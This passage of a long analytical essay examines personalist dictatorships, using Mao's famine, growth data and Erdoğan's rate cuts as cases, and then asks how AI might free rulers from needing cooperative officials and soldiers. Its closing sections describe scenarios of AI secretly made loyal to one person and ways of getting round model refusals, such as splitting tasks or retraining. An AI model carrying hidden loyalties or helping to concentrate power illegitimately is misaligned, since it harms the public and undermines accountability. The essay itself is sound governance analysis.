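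Meng and colleagues found that political zeal explained little of the difference in deaths between provinces, and that the more productive provinces were, if anything, less zealous. This counts against any explanation that relies mainly on a few fanatical provincial leaders, but it doesn't rule out He and Wu's result, because a provincial average can hide large differences between counties.

### How far Mao was responsible

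Much of what caused the deaths did not depend on Mao personally. Collective farming, fixed quotas and the ban on grain markets were party policies that a committee might also have adopted. Thousands of officials exaggerated harvests without individual orders from him.

The Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933, which killed up to 6.5 million people, looks similar. Rural Ukraine kept about 170 kilograms of grain per person in its worst year, and deaths were again highest in the regions that grew the most. In 1957 Mao warned party members against repeating "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain.

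Meng and colleagues see central planning as the common cause, but their cases can't separate the effect of planning from the effect of a ruler whom nobody can restrain. Stalin was already dominant in Moscow by 1932, and the other large famine they mention in a planned economy, North Korea's in the 1990s, also happened under one-man rule. The Soviet Union after Stalin is a better comparison, because it kept collective farms under a leader whom his colleagues could remove. When its harvest failed in 1963, Khrushchev's government bought grain abroad and avoided a famine. But the country was richer by then, so this is only weak evidence that collective leadership made the difference.

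China kept collective farms and fixed quotas for years after the famine, while Mao was still alive, and had no second famine. By 1965 the state had reduced its share of the harvest to about 10 percent. So neither Mao's dominance nor fixed quotas was enough by itself to cause famine. The additional cause was the Leap, which reduced harvests while the state tried to take nearly all of the surplus. Mao started the Leap, bypassed the central planners who might have slowed it down, and refused to retreat at Lushan.

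Mao had also weakened the party's Standing Committee, the body best placed to notice the danger. About seven men on it made almost all the decisions about grain, and Mao cut their meetings from twice a week to six times a year. The government was slow to adjust the quotas, partly because China was large, poor and short of statisticians, and partly because of how Mao governed.

The leadership began to change course in the summer of 1960. It sent workers back to their villages, reduced city rations and let families cook for themselves and grow sweet potatoes on their own plots. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside and began to import more grain than it exported. It used up 30 million tons of reserves, enough to feed about 180 million people for a year at 165 kilograms each. If even a third of that grain was in store in early 1960, releasing it then could have saved a great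 many lives.

This reversal shows that the party could correct a policy, but not that it could overrule Mao. In January 1962 Liu Shaoqi told a conference of 7,000 officials that 30 percent of the disaster was due to nature and 70 percent to human error, according to the encyclopedia article *Great Chinese Famine*. In the same speech he admitted that much of Peng's letter was "factually correct", according to a transcript translated by Schoenhals and Stone (1990) in *More Edited Records*. But he defended the purge and accused Peng of plotting to seize the party and having foreign connections, while Mao interrupted to add to the charges. Schoenhals and Stone think Liu was partly trying to keep Mao's support for the new policies.

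Mao stayed in power after the famine, as Saddam did after the war with Iran. Mao later turned on Liu in the Cultural Revolution, the purge he began in 1966, and Liu died in custody in 1969.

### A council or a free press

The economist Amartya Sen argued that no major famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a relatively free press, because newspapers report where people are starving and elections give the government a reason to act. He often contrasted China with India, which was also very poor but has had no comparable famine since independence in 1947. He noted that at the height of China's famine, the authorities believed they had 100 million tons more grain than they did.

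Mao thought a free press could bring down the government, and treated this as a reason not to have one. At Lushan he observed that China had about 700,000 production brigades, and that if each made one mistake, a newspaper would need at least a year to print them all. He said the state would collapse long before then, and that if a paper printed bad news every day, "we would perish within a week".

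A free press would probably have helped most in 1958. Reporters could have visited the fields that were said to have record yields and found that the claims were false, and officials would have had less to gain from inventing them. The party's newspaper encouraged the lies instead. A council able to overrule Mao would have been less useful at that stage, because its members relied on the same false reports and many of them believed in the Leap.

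By July 1959 the leaders' inability to remove Mao had become a greater obstacle to changing the policy than a lack of information. Peng had put his objections in a letter to Mao, and Mao himself told the meeting that peasants had been serving visiting officials nothing but sweet potato gruel. Newspaper reports might have convinced more of the leaders, but they could not have made Mao change the policy. A council with the power to remove him could have lowered the quotas before the autumn collection.

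It is less certain whether its members would have used the power. Liu attacked Peng even in 1962, when he knew that much of the letter was right. In *Did Peng Zhen Rebel Against Mao?*, a review of a biography of another senior official who had once been Mao's enforcer, Torigian (2026) warns against hoping that party officials will break ranks. But Liu was speaking in front of Mao, who could destroy him and later did. Officials who could safely vote against Mao might have behaved differently.

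The Bengal famine of 1943 is a partial test of what a press can do when the victims cannot vote. The British colonial government played down the famine until *The Statesman*, a British-owned newspaper in Calcutta, published photographs of the dying that August. Sen believed that the paper's reports forced the authorities to organise relief, though a great many people had already died. Unlike British ministers, whom parliament could dismiss, Mao answered to nobody, so even a newspaper as outspoken as *The Statesman* might have had much less effect on him.

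## Economic growth, and Turkey's interest-rate cuts of 2021 to 2023

Disasters like China's famine are rare, and most research on personalist rule and the economy concerns ordinary growth. In a comparison by Blattman and colleagues covering 1961 to 2010, economies grew by an average of 2.4 percent a year in democracies, 2.3 percent in dictatorships whose institutions restrain the leader, and 1.4 percent in personalist dictatorships. An extra percentage point of growth every year makes a country 64 percent richer after fifty years than it would otherwise have been. But personalist rulers may govern countries that would have grown slowly anyway.

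### A growth penalty, on some measures

To deal with this problem, Blattman and colleagues followed up to 179 countries from 1960 to 2010. Their model is

log income per person = a × dictatorship + b × personalist dictatorship + income in each of the previous four years + country effect + year effect + error

Each regime variable is 1 if the description fits and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient a is the difference between a democracy and an institutionalized dictatorship (one that can restrain its leader), and b is the further difference if the dictatorship is personalist. With the country effect, the estimates come from comparing each country with itself over time, and the year effect absorbs worldwide shocks. The model includes past income because regimes often change during slumps. Without it, a recession that began before a new ruler took power would be counted as an effect of his rule.

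The researchers classified governments as dictatorships or not in eight different ways. In five of these classifications, a move to dictatorship was associated with 0.5 to 0.8 percent lower income in the first year, and in the other three there was no clear difference. The researchers then used six measures of personalism to separate personalist dictatorships from the rest.

| Measure of personalism | Income in the first year, relative to other dictatorships | Statistically significant |
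|---|---|---|
| Power consolidation (control of offices, freedom from party and army) | −1.0% or −1.1%, depending on the coding of dictatorship | Yes |
| Veto players (branches of government able to block a policy) | −0.9% | Yes |
| Regime category, fixed for a regime's whole life | −0.6% | No |
| Latent personalism (control of party and security forces) | +0.1% | No |
| Executive constraints | +0.1% | No |
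| Presidentialism (weakness of legal checks on the executive) | +0.2% | No |

Only two of the six measures clearly show a penalty. The study's conclusion is therefore only that if dictatorship harms growth, the harm is concentrated in personalist regimes. Institutionalized dictatorships did not differ significantly from democracies on any measure.

The results vary because the measures pick out different governments. Correlations between them range from 0.12 to 0.46, and most are around 0.2. For example, they all classify Pinochet's Chile as personalist, but they differ on Mao's China. Latent personalism is probably the closest to the concept of personalist rule used in research on war and nuclear weapons, and it shows no growth penalty.

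The two clear results held in many checks, including dropping each country in turn, leaving out planned economies and using seven other GDP series. With the other series, the penalty measured with the fixed regime categories grew and usually became statistically significant by a lenient standard. But with three of them, personalist dictatorships did significantly better than other dictatorships by the presidentialism measure. Satellite images of lights at night showed no consistent sign that personalist rulers misreport GDP more than others.

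When the researchers studied growth rates instead of income levels, power consolidation and veto players were associated with annual growth that was 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points lower. A country that grows at 1.3 percent a year instead of 2.3 percent will be about 18 percent poorer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been.

Blattman and colleagues urge caution about causal claims from this kind of comparison. Their own comparison assumes that, once the model accounts for past income, nothing else that affects the economy tends to change when the regime does. They also acknowledge that sorting regimes into two groups discards information. Regime changes are also fairly rare. On the power consolidation measure, dictatorships became personalist 43 times and stopped being personalist 34 times.

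The evidence on why growth suffers is weaker still. On the power consolidation measure, personalist dictatorships had about 4 percent less private investment than other dictatorships, lower productivity and more riots. On the veto players measure, private investment was no lower, but school enrolment was lower, child mortality was slightly higher and civil war was more common. Blattman and colleagues conclude only that some combination of low private investment, poor public goods and conflict is responsible. The associations are separate, so they don't show how much of the slower growth each factor explains.

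### A penalty only at the top?

The political scientist Joan Timoneda has found that economic performance is worse only above roughly the 91st percentile of personalism. If so, a leader who moves from the 85th percentile to the 95th does measurable harm to the economy, even though a larger move from the 40th to the 70th does none. The finding is relevant to AI because AI could push rulers towards the top of the scale, where the harm occurs.

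Timoneda uses latent personalism data, the kind on which Blattman and colleagues found no penalty. The two findings are compatible because Blattman and colleagues split that measure at the median. If the most personalist 9 percent of dictatorships each lost 2 percent of their income and the rest lost nothing, the average loss in the upper half would be only 0.36 percent, because those regimes make up 18 percent of it. Blattman and colleagues' margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points either way, too wide to detect a difference that small. Their estimate for latent personalism is consistent with a first-year loss of up to about 3 percent in the top 9 percent of dictatorships.

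The threshold is harder to reconcile with the results for power consolidation. That measure counts about 57 percent of dictatorship years as personalist and still shows an average loss of 1 percent. If the whole loss came from the most extreme 9 percent of dictatorships, they would have to lose about 6 percent in the first year, a severe recession. The loss on this measure is more likely spread over many regimes. The two studies therefore differ mainly in how they measure personalism.

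An exact figure like the 91st percentile also deserves some scepticism, because a few unusually bad or good economies could move the threshold a long way. The latent personalism data in *The Personalist Penalty* cover about 3,800 country-years of dictatorship. The top 9 percent is about 340 country-years, the equivalent of 23 rulers who each lasted fifteen years.

### Low growth and erratic policy

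Low growth and erratic policy are different problems. An economy that grows by 1 percent every year has the same average growth rate as one that alternates between 8 percent growth and a 6 percent contraction. Growth can also swing because of oil prices or the weather while government policy stays the same.

Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, calculated average annual growth for each country in each decade since 1790. These averages varied more among autocracies, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.1 among democracies. In the worst tenth of autocratic decades, income per person shrank by at least 1.6 percent a year, while at the tenth percentile for democracies it grew slightly. Growth also varied more from year to year within autocracies. When Knutsen compared each country only with itself over time, that gap roughly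 halved, and it was no longer statistically significant if countries were classed simply as democracies or autocracies.

This comparison is between autocracies and democracies, so it does not show that personalist rulers have more volatile economies than party leaderships do. The raw data in *The Personalist Penalty* suggest that they may not. Growth varied much more in both kinds of dictatorship than in democracies, and personalist regimes stood out for their low average growth. Knutsen's data, which classify regimes differently and go back much further, also show personalist regimes growing about one percentage point a year more slowly than single-party regimes. But dictatorships whose legislatures could restrain the leader grew no faster than other dictatorships, and perhaps slower, so not every kind of restraint seems to help growth.

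A 2005 study by Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, which Knutsen describes, provides better evidence that individual rulers matter. They looked at leaders who died naturally in office, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed after autocrats died but not after democratic leaders did, and the effect was stronger where the autocrat had faced fewer constraints. This suggests that an unconstrained ruler can make growth better or worse, though it does not show that such rulers keep changing their minds.

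The claim that personalist rule makes policy unpredictable rests mostly on argument. In an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2025), Blattman says that when economic decisions depend on one person's whims, "policy becomes unpredictable, investment dries up, and growth suffers". This is plausible, because an investor who builds a factory under one set of rules can lose money if the ruler changes them. But his study with Gehlbach and Yu measured investment and growth, not how often policy changed.

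Policy changes made on a whim would be difficult to count, because a researcher would need comparable records of policy in many countries and some way to tell a whim from a sensible response to new conditions. Interest rates are among the easier policies to study because central banks publish every change. Between July 2019 and the end of 2024, Turkey's central bank switched between cutting and raising rates four times, while the US Federal Reserve switched twice. The bigger difference is that in 2021 the Turkish bank began to cut rates while inflation was rising.

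### Erdoğan and the central bank

Recep Tayyip Erdoğan has led Turkey since 2003, as prime minister and from 2014 as president. In 2018 a new constitutional system gave the president sole executive power, and a decree that July let him choose the central bank's governor himself.

Erdoğan has said for years that high interest rates cause inflation. In his account, companies pass the cost of borrowing on to their customers, so cheaper loans should lead to lower prices. He has also cited Islam's prohibition of usury. Most economists believe that high rates reduce inflation, because they discourage borrowing and spending and give people a reason to hold the currency, which keeps imports affordable.

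Erdoğan is right that interest is a cost, but it is usually a small one. Suppose interest makes up 5 percent of a company's costs and imported materials make up 30 percent. If interest rates fall from 19 to 14 percent, the company's costs fall by a little over 1 percent. If the currency then loses a third of its value, imports become 50 percent more expensive and costs rise by 15 percent. (The company is invented, but those are roughly the changes in Turkey's interest rate and currency in the last four months of 2021.)

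Erdoğan dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years. He removed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019, saying that Çetinkaya had ignored requests to lower rates. At its next meeting, the bank cut its main rate from 24 to 19.75 percent, according to FocusEconomics' *Interest Rate in Turkey*. The cut was the largest in nearly two decades and much larger than markets expected, though falling inflation and weak demand made some reduction reasonable. Çetinkaya's successor, Murat Uysal, lowered the rate to 8.25 percent and lost his job in November 2020, after the lira fell to record lows. Naci Ağbal then raised the rate to 19 percent, and Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase.

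The next governor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, began cutting interest rates in September 2021. In October Erdoğan removed three members of the rate-setting committee, including two deputy governors. The bank went on cutting rates until February 2023.

| Date | Policy rate | Official annual inflation | Lira per US dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021, before the first cut | 19% | 19.3% (August) | 8.6 |
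| End of December 2021 | 14% | 36.1% | 13.3 |
| End of October 2022 | 10.5% | 85.5% | 18.6 |
| May 2023, around the election | 8.5% | 39.6% | 20 |
| March 2024 | 50% | 68.5% | 32 |
| August 2026 | 37% | 30.1% (November) | 48 |

When interest rates are far below inflation, borrowers gain at savers' expense. Someone who borrowed 100 lira at 20 percent in October 2021 owed 120 lira a year later, when goods that had cost 100 lira cost about 185. The repayment was worth only about 65 lira at October 2021 prices. Lira savings lost value in the same way, so many people bought dollars, cars or property instead.

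On 20 December 2021, after the lira had briefly passed 18 to the dollar, the government promised to compensate holders of special lira deposits if the currency fell further. The lira recovered within hours. The promise let the central bank keep interest rates low, but the public would bear the cost if the lira fell again.

Turkey's economy grew by more than 5 percent in 2022, helped by cheap credit, so a study of growth alone might count that year as a success. *The Personalist Penalty* found no robust difference in inflation crises between personalist and other dictatorships. The Turkish case therefore shows what one ruler can do to monetary policy, but it is weak evidence of how personalist rulers usually behave.

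The official inflation figures may be too low. ENAG, a group of independent Turkish researchers, put annual inflation in October 2022 at about 185 percent, more than twice the official rate. The gap has since narrowed. Euronews' *Kasımda yıllık enflasyon* (2026) gives an official rate of 30.08 percent for November 2026 and an ENAG estimate of 44.57 percent. In January 2022, Erdoğan replaced the head of the statistics agency, weeks after it reported inflation of 36 percent. This gave officials a reason to worry about reporting high inflation, though it does not prove that anyone falsified later figures.

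Still, Erdoğan did not lack information. Even the official figures showed prices rising faster than at any time in more than twenty years, exchange rates were public, and many economists openly criticised the cuts. Ağbal had also shown what an orthodox governor would do. The main problem was that nobody at the central bank could keep raising rates against the president's wishes and stay in office.

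### How much was due to world prices

Inflation rose almost everywhere in 2021 and 2022, first as economies reopened after the pandemic and then as Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up energy and food prices. Turkey imports most of its energy, so it would have had high inflation under any policy.

The scale and timing of Turkey's inflation suggest that domestic policy caused most of it. In October 2022 inflation peaked at 10.6 percent in the euro area and reached 85.5 percent in Turkey. Turkish inflation had also nearly doubled between August and December 2021, before Russia invaded Ukraine. Brazil is a closer comparison because, like Turkey, it has a history of high inflation and a volatile currency. Its central bank, which had recently gained formal autonomy, raised its rate from 2 to 13.75 percent between March 2021 and August 2022, and inflation there peaked at about 12 percent.

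The comparison is rough, since Brazil exports food and oil and Turkey started with higher inflation. A fall in the lira also increases what Turks pay when world prices rise, so the effects of domestic policy and global inflation are hard to separate completely.

### The reversal after the election

Erdoğan won a presidential run-off on 28 May 2023. Within two weeks he appointed Mehmet Şimşek, a former finance minister whom investors trusted, to run the economy, and Hafize Gaye Erkan, a former American bank executive, to run the central bank. The central bank raised its rate to 15 percent in June, 25 percent in August and 35 percent in October. By then, even the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah (2023) was writing about a "U-turn in economic policies". The rate reached 50 percent in March 2024 (*CBRT Repo Rate*).

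The damage has taken much longer to repair than it took to cause. Inflation rose again, to 75 percent in May 2024, before falling steadily. The bank lowered its rate to 37 percent by January 2026, but that November it raised its inflation forecasts from 28 to 29.5 percent for the end of 2026 and from 15 to 21 percent for the end of 2027, according to Xinhua's *Türkiye raises 2026 year-end inflation forecast to 29.5 pct* (2026). The governor, Fatih Karahan, partly blamed higher energy and freight costs connected with the conflict over Iran.

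The bank's response to that conflict shows how far its policy has changed since 2021, when it cut interest rates as inflation rose. After the war resumed on 28 February 2026, the bank stopped lending at its main rate of 37 percent and made commercial banks borrow at 40 percent (Nazli, 2026, *Turkey revives one-week repo auctions*). It did not resume lending at 37 percent until August.

Elections may have helped force the correction. Erdoğan needed a run-off to win in 2023, his party faced important local elections in March 2024, and voters were angry about the cost of living. A ruler who didn't have to face elections could have delayed the correction for longer.

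But the timing also suggests that elections made things worse for a while. Cheap loans and public spending are popular before a vote, and Erdoğan waited until he had won before he raised rates. By then he had little choice but to act soon, even with the next presidential election five years away, because the central bank was running out of dollars to support the lira. Its net foreign reserves had fallen below zero in the month he won, for the first time since 2002. The change was also quick because he controlled appointments and could replace the whole economic leadership without anyone's consent.

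### Whether Turkey counts as personalist

Erdoğan fits the definition of a personalist ruler fairly well within his own party and government. But unlike Saddam Hussein and Mao, he could have been voted out, as late as 2023, and opposition parties had won Istanbul and Ankara in 2019. Blattman and colleagues call Turkey a hybrid regime, meaning one that mixes democratic and autocratic features, and describe power there as highly concentrated, especially after a failed coup in 2016. The Varieties of Democracy project, whose data Knutsen uses, has classed Turkey as an electoral autocracy since the mid-2010s.

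Campos (2026), in *The Political U*, estimates that hybrid regimes lower economic performance by 20 percent compared with both democracies and full autocracies. If Turkey is classed as hybrid, its weakness could come from its mixture of institutions rather than from the power of one man. Blattman and colleagues tested the two explanations together. Full autocracies did better than hybrid ones on one of three classifications, as Campos would expect. But the penalty for personalism, whether measured by power consolidation or by veto players, remained on all three, so hybrid institutions alone do not explain it. Their data end in 2010, before Erdoğan had gained most of his power over the central bank.

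## If AI removes the people who can restrain a ruler

Erdoğan controlled appointments to Turkey's central bank, but he still needed a governor willing to cut interest rates. Saddam needed six divisions of the Republican Guard to seize Kuwait, and Mao needed thousands of local officials to collect grain. If AI systems could do this work, a ruler would depend on far fewer people who might refuse.

### The argument that AI could replace officials and soldiers

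Tom Davidson, who studies advanced AI at the research organisation Forethought, thinks a ruler's dependence on soldiers and officials is an important limit on power. He told Selcuk Gultasli in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power* that soldiers can refuse an illegal order and officials can delay a dubious one. But developers could build AI for "complete obedience", which would let one person command a huge workforce of AI officials, drones and robots.

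His colleague Rose Hadshar made a similar argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Today, anyone who wants to stage a coup or invade a country needs many willing people, which "puts a limit on how crazy your project can be". She expects AI to remove that limit. In one of her scenarios, a head of state pushes for the AI systems in government and the army to be loyal to him personally. In another, the head of an AI company secretly builds such loyalty into systems that governments later buy.

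Most research on personalist rule concerns whether colleagues can dismiss the leader. Davidson and Hadshar worry more about losing subordinates who can refuse orders. Even Saddam and Mao never fully escaped that restraint, but it did little to stop their worst decisions. Saddam's Republican Guard overran Kuwait within hours, and many of Mao's officials took more grain than villages could spare. For wars and famines, losing this restraint might change less than Davidson fears. It may matter more than the record shows, though, because a ruler who expects his army to refuse an order may never give it.

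### Whether rulers will still need people

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives dictators new powers of surveillance, but they still rely on people to carry out coercion, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

A Chinese anti-corruption system called Zero Trust compared records from over 150 state databases and flagged 8,700 officials suspected of embezzling money or favouring relatives, according to Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored, whom Beijing still needed in order to govern.

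Even if AI doesn't replace officials, surveillance can weaken their ability to restrain a ruler. Maria Nagawa, a political scientist, argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (2026) that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. AI can combine records that governments once kept in separate systems, which lets leaders find and punish disloyal officials in large numbers. An official who would have quietly delayed an order may carry it out if he expects to be caught delaying it.

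Gunitsky, who developed his argument with the security expert Bruce Schneier, thinks that replacing officials with AI would leave a ruler dependent on the engineers who maintain it. Because their work is too technical for him to check, they could decide which threats he hears about, or delay warnings while a rival marches on the capital. Russia has already made concessions to keep technical workers. When IT specialists began leaving after the invasion of Ukraine, the government offered them deferments from conscription, subsidised their mortgages and exempted their firms from taxes.

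Engineers who can betray a ruler will not necessarily restrain his policies. A central committee can dismiss a leader because a war is going badly. But a few well-paid engineers may care little about the war as long as they keep their privileges, and they may desert him for reasons unrelated to it. A ruler who depended on them would still fear betrayal, but he would not have to justify an invasion to anyone.

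Lian and Davidson disagree less than they seem to, because Lian writes about AI that watches people and Davidson mainly about future AI that acts in their place. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she would not be very worried about extreme concentrations of power if AI stayed at its current level. Davidson puts the chance of an "intelligence explosion" within five years, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, at about 50 percent. Some governments already plan to automate much of their office work. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Lian's objection will remain strong until machines can also make arrests, guard prisons and put down revolts.

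### What the earlier findings predict

If AI eventually freed a ruler from needing anyone's cooperation, whether he made worse decisions would depend on why personalist rulers start more disputes today.

If personalist rulers are reckless because nobody can punish them, a ruler should be even more reckless once AI has removed the people who can restrain him. The invented ruler in the earlier example gains 100 from victory, loses 20 by fighting and loses another 80 if someone punishes him for a defeat. Cutting the chance of punishment from 60 to 10 percent lowered the chance of winning he needed to justify a war from 46 to 26 percent. Removing the punishment altogether lowers it to 20 percent.

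Most of that change happens before the ruler is completely safe. A dictator like Saddam, whose colleagues already could not remove him, has little punishment to fear, so AI would make him only slightly more willing to fight. It would have a much larger effect on a president or party leader who now answers to other people. On this reasoning, AI would add most to the risk of war in countries whose leaders still face real restraint.

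AI could also reduce a ruler's personal losses from war, which would make even a ruler who was already secure more willing to fight. If drones replaced conscripts and those losses fell from 20 to 5, a ruler safe from punishment would fight whenever the chance of winning exceeded 5 percent.

If personalist rulers start disputes mainly because violent people are more likely to win power by force, however, this selection effect implies that someone who gained sole power through technology might start fewer disputes than past personalist rulers. Many of the rulers in the existing data took power by force, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that former rebels were especially likely to pursue nuclear weapons. An elected president or the head of an AI company has usually not led a rebellion or killed rivals.

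But that person would have been selected in a different way. Somebody who makes military software secretly loyal to them, or cancels an election using obedient machines, has deceived colleagues and taken an enormous risk. Nobody knows whether such people are more or less warlike than former rebels. Selection would be weaker if power shifted gradually through wealth and influence, which Hadshar also thinks possible. Existing dictators who acquire AI would already have gone through selection when they came to power.

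Fear of overthrow complicates the prediction further, because an insecure leader may risk war to stay in power. If AI made coups and revolts nearly impossible, he would lose that motive. Suppose that the ruler in the example also has a 20 percent chance of being overthrown if he stays at peace, and that winning a war would remove that risk.

| The ruler's position | Lowest chance of winning at which he fights |
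|---|---|
| Could fall in peacetime or after a defeat | 35% |
| Safe in peacetime, but could fall after a defeat | 46% |
| Safe in both | 20% |

Security at home makes this ruler more peaceful only if losing a war could still remove him from power. AI might protect him from his own generals and citizens, but a foreign army could still depose him, as the Americans deposed Saddam Hussein in 2003. He would then have good reason to avoid war with strong enemies, but much less reason to avoid it with weak ones.

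The ruler may also never feel safe. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article that Lian co-wrote, notes that any system for predicting who is dangerous makes mistakes. Suppose a government has a million officials, 100 of whom are plotting, and its system catches 99 percent of the plotters but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will flag 99 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. Punishing everyone it flags would create thousands of new enemies, while requiring stronger evidence would let more plotters escape. A ruler who knew this might still fear a coup and so still have a motive to gamble.

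More power would not by itself correct a ruler's false beliefs. AI might give him better advice than frightened officials do, but that would depend on who built it and what he allowed it to tell him.

### Faster and further

AI might let a ruler reach Saddam's degree of control sooner, or give him more control than Saddam ever had. The evidence applies differently to each possibility.

A ruler who gains full control sooner mainly spends more years at a dangerous level of power. For example, a ruler might govern for twenty years, with a yearly risk of starting a war of 1 percent until he has full control and 2 percent afterwards. If he needs ten years to gain control, the chance that he starts at least one war is 26 percent. If he needs only two years, the chance is 32 percent. If he still needs ten years but then faces so few constraints that his yearly risk is 4 percent, the chance is 40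 percent.

These rates are invented, and the evidence that the risk of war rises steadily with personalism is weak. In Wright's within-country comparison, the effect of greater personalism on conflict was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Timoneda finds that economic performance suffers only near the top of the scale, which suggests that the extremes matter most. If war followed the same pattern, AI that moved a ruler slightly up the scale but across a threshold near the top could raise the risk much more than AI that moved a ruler from the middle to just below it. But nobody has shown that the same threshold applies to war.

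Any cut in the invented ruler's chance of being punished makes him more willing to fight, so he has no such threshold. A cut of one percentage point matters somewhat more when the chance is already low. Both results follow from the formula and are not evidence about real rulers.

Events could also speed up. Davidson told Gultasli that technology and political crises might move about ten times faster than in the past, so a decision that now takes a day would in effect take ten. Saddam had five and a half months between seizing Kuwait and the start of the bombing. At ten times the pace, colleagues who wanted to make him withdraw would have had 17 days. Argentina's junta, which failed to use the three weeks between its landing and the British counterattack, would have had about two days.

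Davidson recognizes that this pressure could lead democracies to hand decisions to a single leader who can act quickly, which he considers extremely dangerous. He would prefer to use AI to speed up consultation and negotiation while elected governments still make the final decisions. If that worked, leaders would have less excuse for bypassing the people who can stop them.

### Longer rule

AI that prevented coups and revolts could keep a ruler in office for much longer. Even a small yearly risk of war becomes large over a long reign:

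| Risk of starting a war each year | Chance of at least one war in 10 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% |

The chance that a ruler starts at least one war is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, where r is the yearly risk and n is the number of years in power. In this illustration, a fairly cautious ruler who governs for fifty years is more likely to start a war than one with twice the yearly risk who governs for ten.

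But a ruler's successors could start wars too. If every government had a yearly risk of 1 percent, the country's chance of starting a war within fifty years would be 39 percent whether it had one ruler or ten in succession. Long rule makes war more likely only if the ruler is more dangerous than the people who would have replaced him. If a ruler with a yearly risk of 2 percent leaves after ten years and governments with a risk of 1 percent follow for forty, the chance of at least one war is about 45 percent, compared with 64 percent if he stays for all fifty.

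Losing the change that a new ruler can bring could therefore matter more than having one ruler for longer. China changed course on many policies after Mao died, and Jones and Olken found that economic growth changed after autocrats' deaths, sometimes for the better. Even a ruler whom AI keeps secure will die, but he might pass obedient systems to a chosen heir, as the Kims have passed on control of North Korea, and the heir could keep the same policies.

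The calculation also assumes that the risk is constant and that each year is independent. A ruler may learn from a damaging war, or grow more isolated as he ages. Saddam invaded Iran in his second year as president and Kuwait in his twelfth. Putin had led Russia for more than two decades before he tried to take Kyiv.

### Rulers unlike those in the data

The studies of war and growth mostly cover governments between 1946 and 2010. Every ruler in these studies needed soldiers, police and tax collectors. Researchers can compare Saddam with Khrushchev, but they have never observed a ruler who needed no one, so predictions about such a ruler depend on theory.

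The studies also provide little evidence about heads of AI companies. A company head who came to dominate a government would inherit its army and its foreign disputes, and might resemble other civilian rulers. One who dominated the government from outside would mainly decide what AI to build and who could use it. Hadshar thinks those could become the most important political decisions, but no dataset records how well unrestrained people have made them.

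Erdoğan, an elected leader, cut interest rates while voters could still remove him, and reversed course when Turkey was running out of dollars. A president with obedient AI might face the same limit for a while, since a central bank cannot print foreign currency. If he could also ignore voters, he would have less reason to care how high inflation rose before the foreign currency ran out.

Most rulers would have to get their AI from abroad, which could restrain them in a new way. Gunitsky notes that OpenAI and Oracle, both American companies, will operate a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 an American export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut them off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A dictator who relied on such systems to control his police would have to consider Washington's reaction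 before invading a neighbour, though Washington might tolerate the invasion if it suited American interests.

Davidson has suggested that the United States might eventually produce 99 percent of the world's output. No other country could then restrain the American president by force. War between states might become rarer, because weaker governments would give way rather than fight a war they were certain to lose. The number of disputes could therefore fall even as one ruler became able to impose almost anything.

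A ruler's mistakes, however, would be harder to escape. Foreign armies drove Saddam's forces out of Kuwait, China imported grain to end its famine, and about a million Russians left their country after the invasion of Ukraine. If a single ruler controlled nearly the whole world economy, no outside army would be strong enough to stop him, few foreign suppliers could make up for his failures, and people might have nowhere else to go.

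Davidson proposes giving American allies the ability to disable AI data centres if the United States breaks a promise to share its most advanced systems. He sees this as a way to keep the peace, because Washington would have a strong reason to keep its promise. The same ability could restrain an American president who threatened an ally. It could also frighten a ruler whose hold on power depended on those data centres, and give him a reason to attack whoever could disable them.

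### Whether AI could refuse instead

Some AI developers want their systems to refuse the kinds of orders that Davidson and Hadshar fear. In a document it calls a constitution, Anthropic instructs its model Claude to "refuse to assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if the request comes from Anthropic. Anthropic compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* calls this encouragement of conscientious objection the document's most striking feature.

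OpenAI relies more on listed prohibitions. Its *Model Spec* (October 2025) prohibits using its models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic processes. Otherwise, the models follow a chain of command in which OpenAI's instructions outrank developers' instructions, which outrank users'. OpenAI admits that the models it sells do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

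OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company doesn't train models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, because that would make OpenAI the judge of morality for a very large number of people. This is a serious objection to relying on AI refusals, since a company that decided which governments its models would obey would hold a great deal of unaccountable power. But a model that obeys every lawful order offers little protection against a ruler who can change the law.

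AI refusals could in some ways be more reliable than officials' refusals. Chinese officials who objected to grain collection risked their careers and freedom, whereas a model has no career or family for a ruler to threaten. Every copy of a model could also refuse at once, which would stop far more work than a few honest civil servants resigning.

That uniformity is also a weakness. Suppose a plan needs 1,000 officials, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all of them comply is about 1 in 23,000. If 1,000 copies of one model do the work instead, and the model as a whole has a 1 percent chance of refusing, there is a 99 percent chance that every copy complies. How well the model restrains a ruler also depends on its training. A ruler who can change that training removes every refusal at once, whereas Stalin and Mao had to purge people.

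A ruler could also try to get around the refusals without changing the training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) acknowledges that Claude usually can't verify who is giving it instructions or why, and that people may split a harmful task into parts that look innocent. A human clerk may not see what his work is for either, but he may find out from colleagues or the news. The ruler could instead choose a model from a developer that imposes no such rule, or have his own engineers build one.

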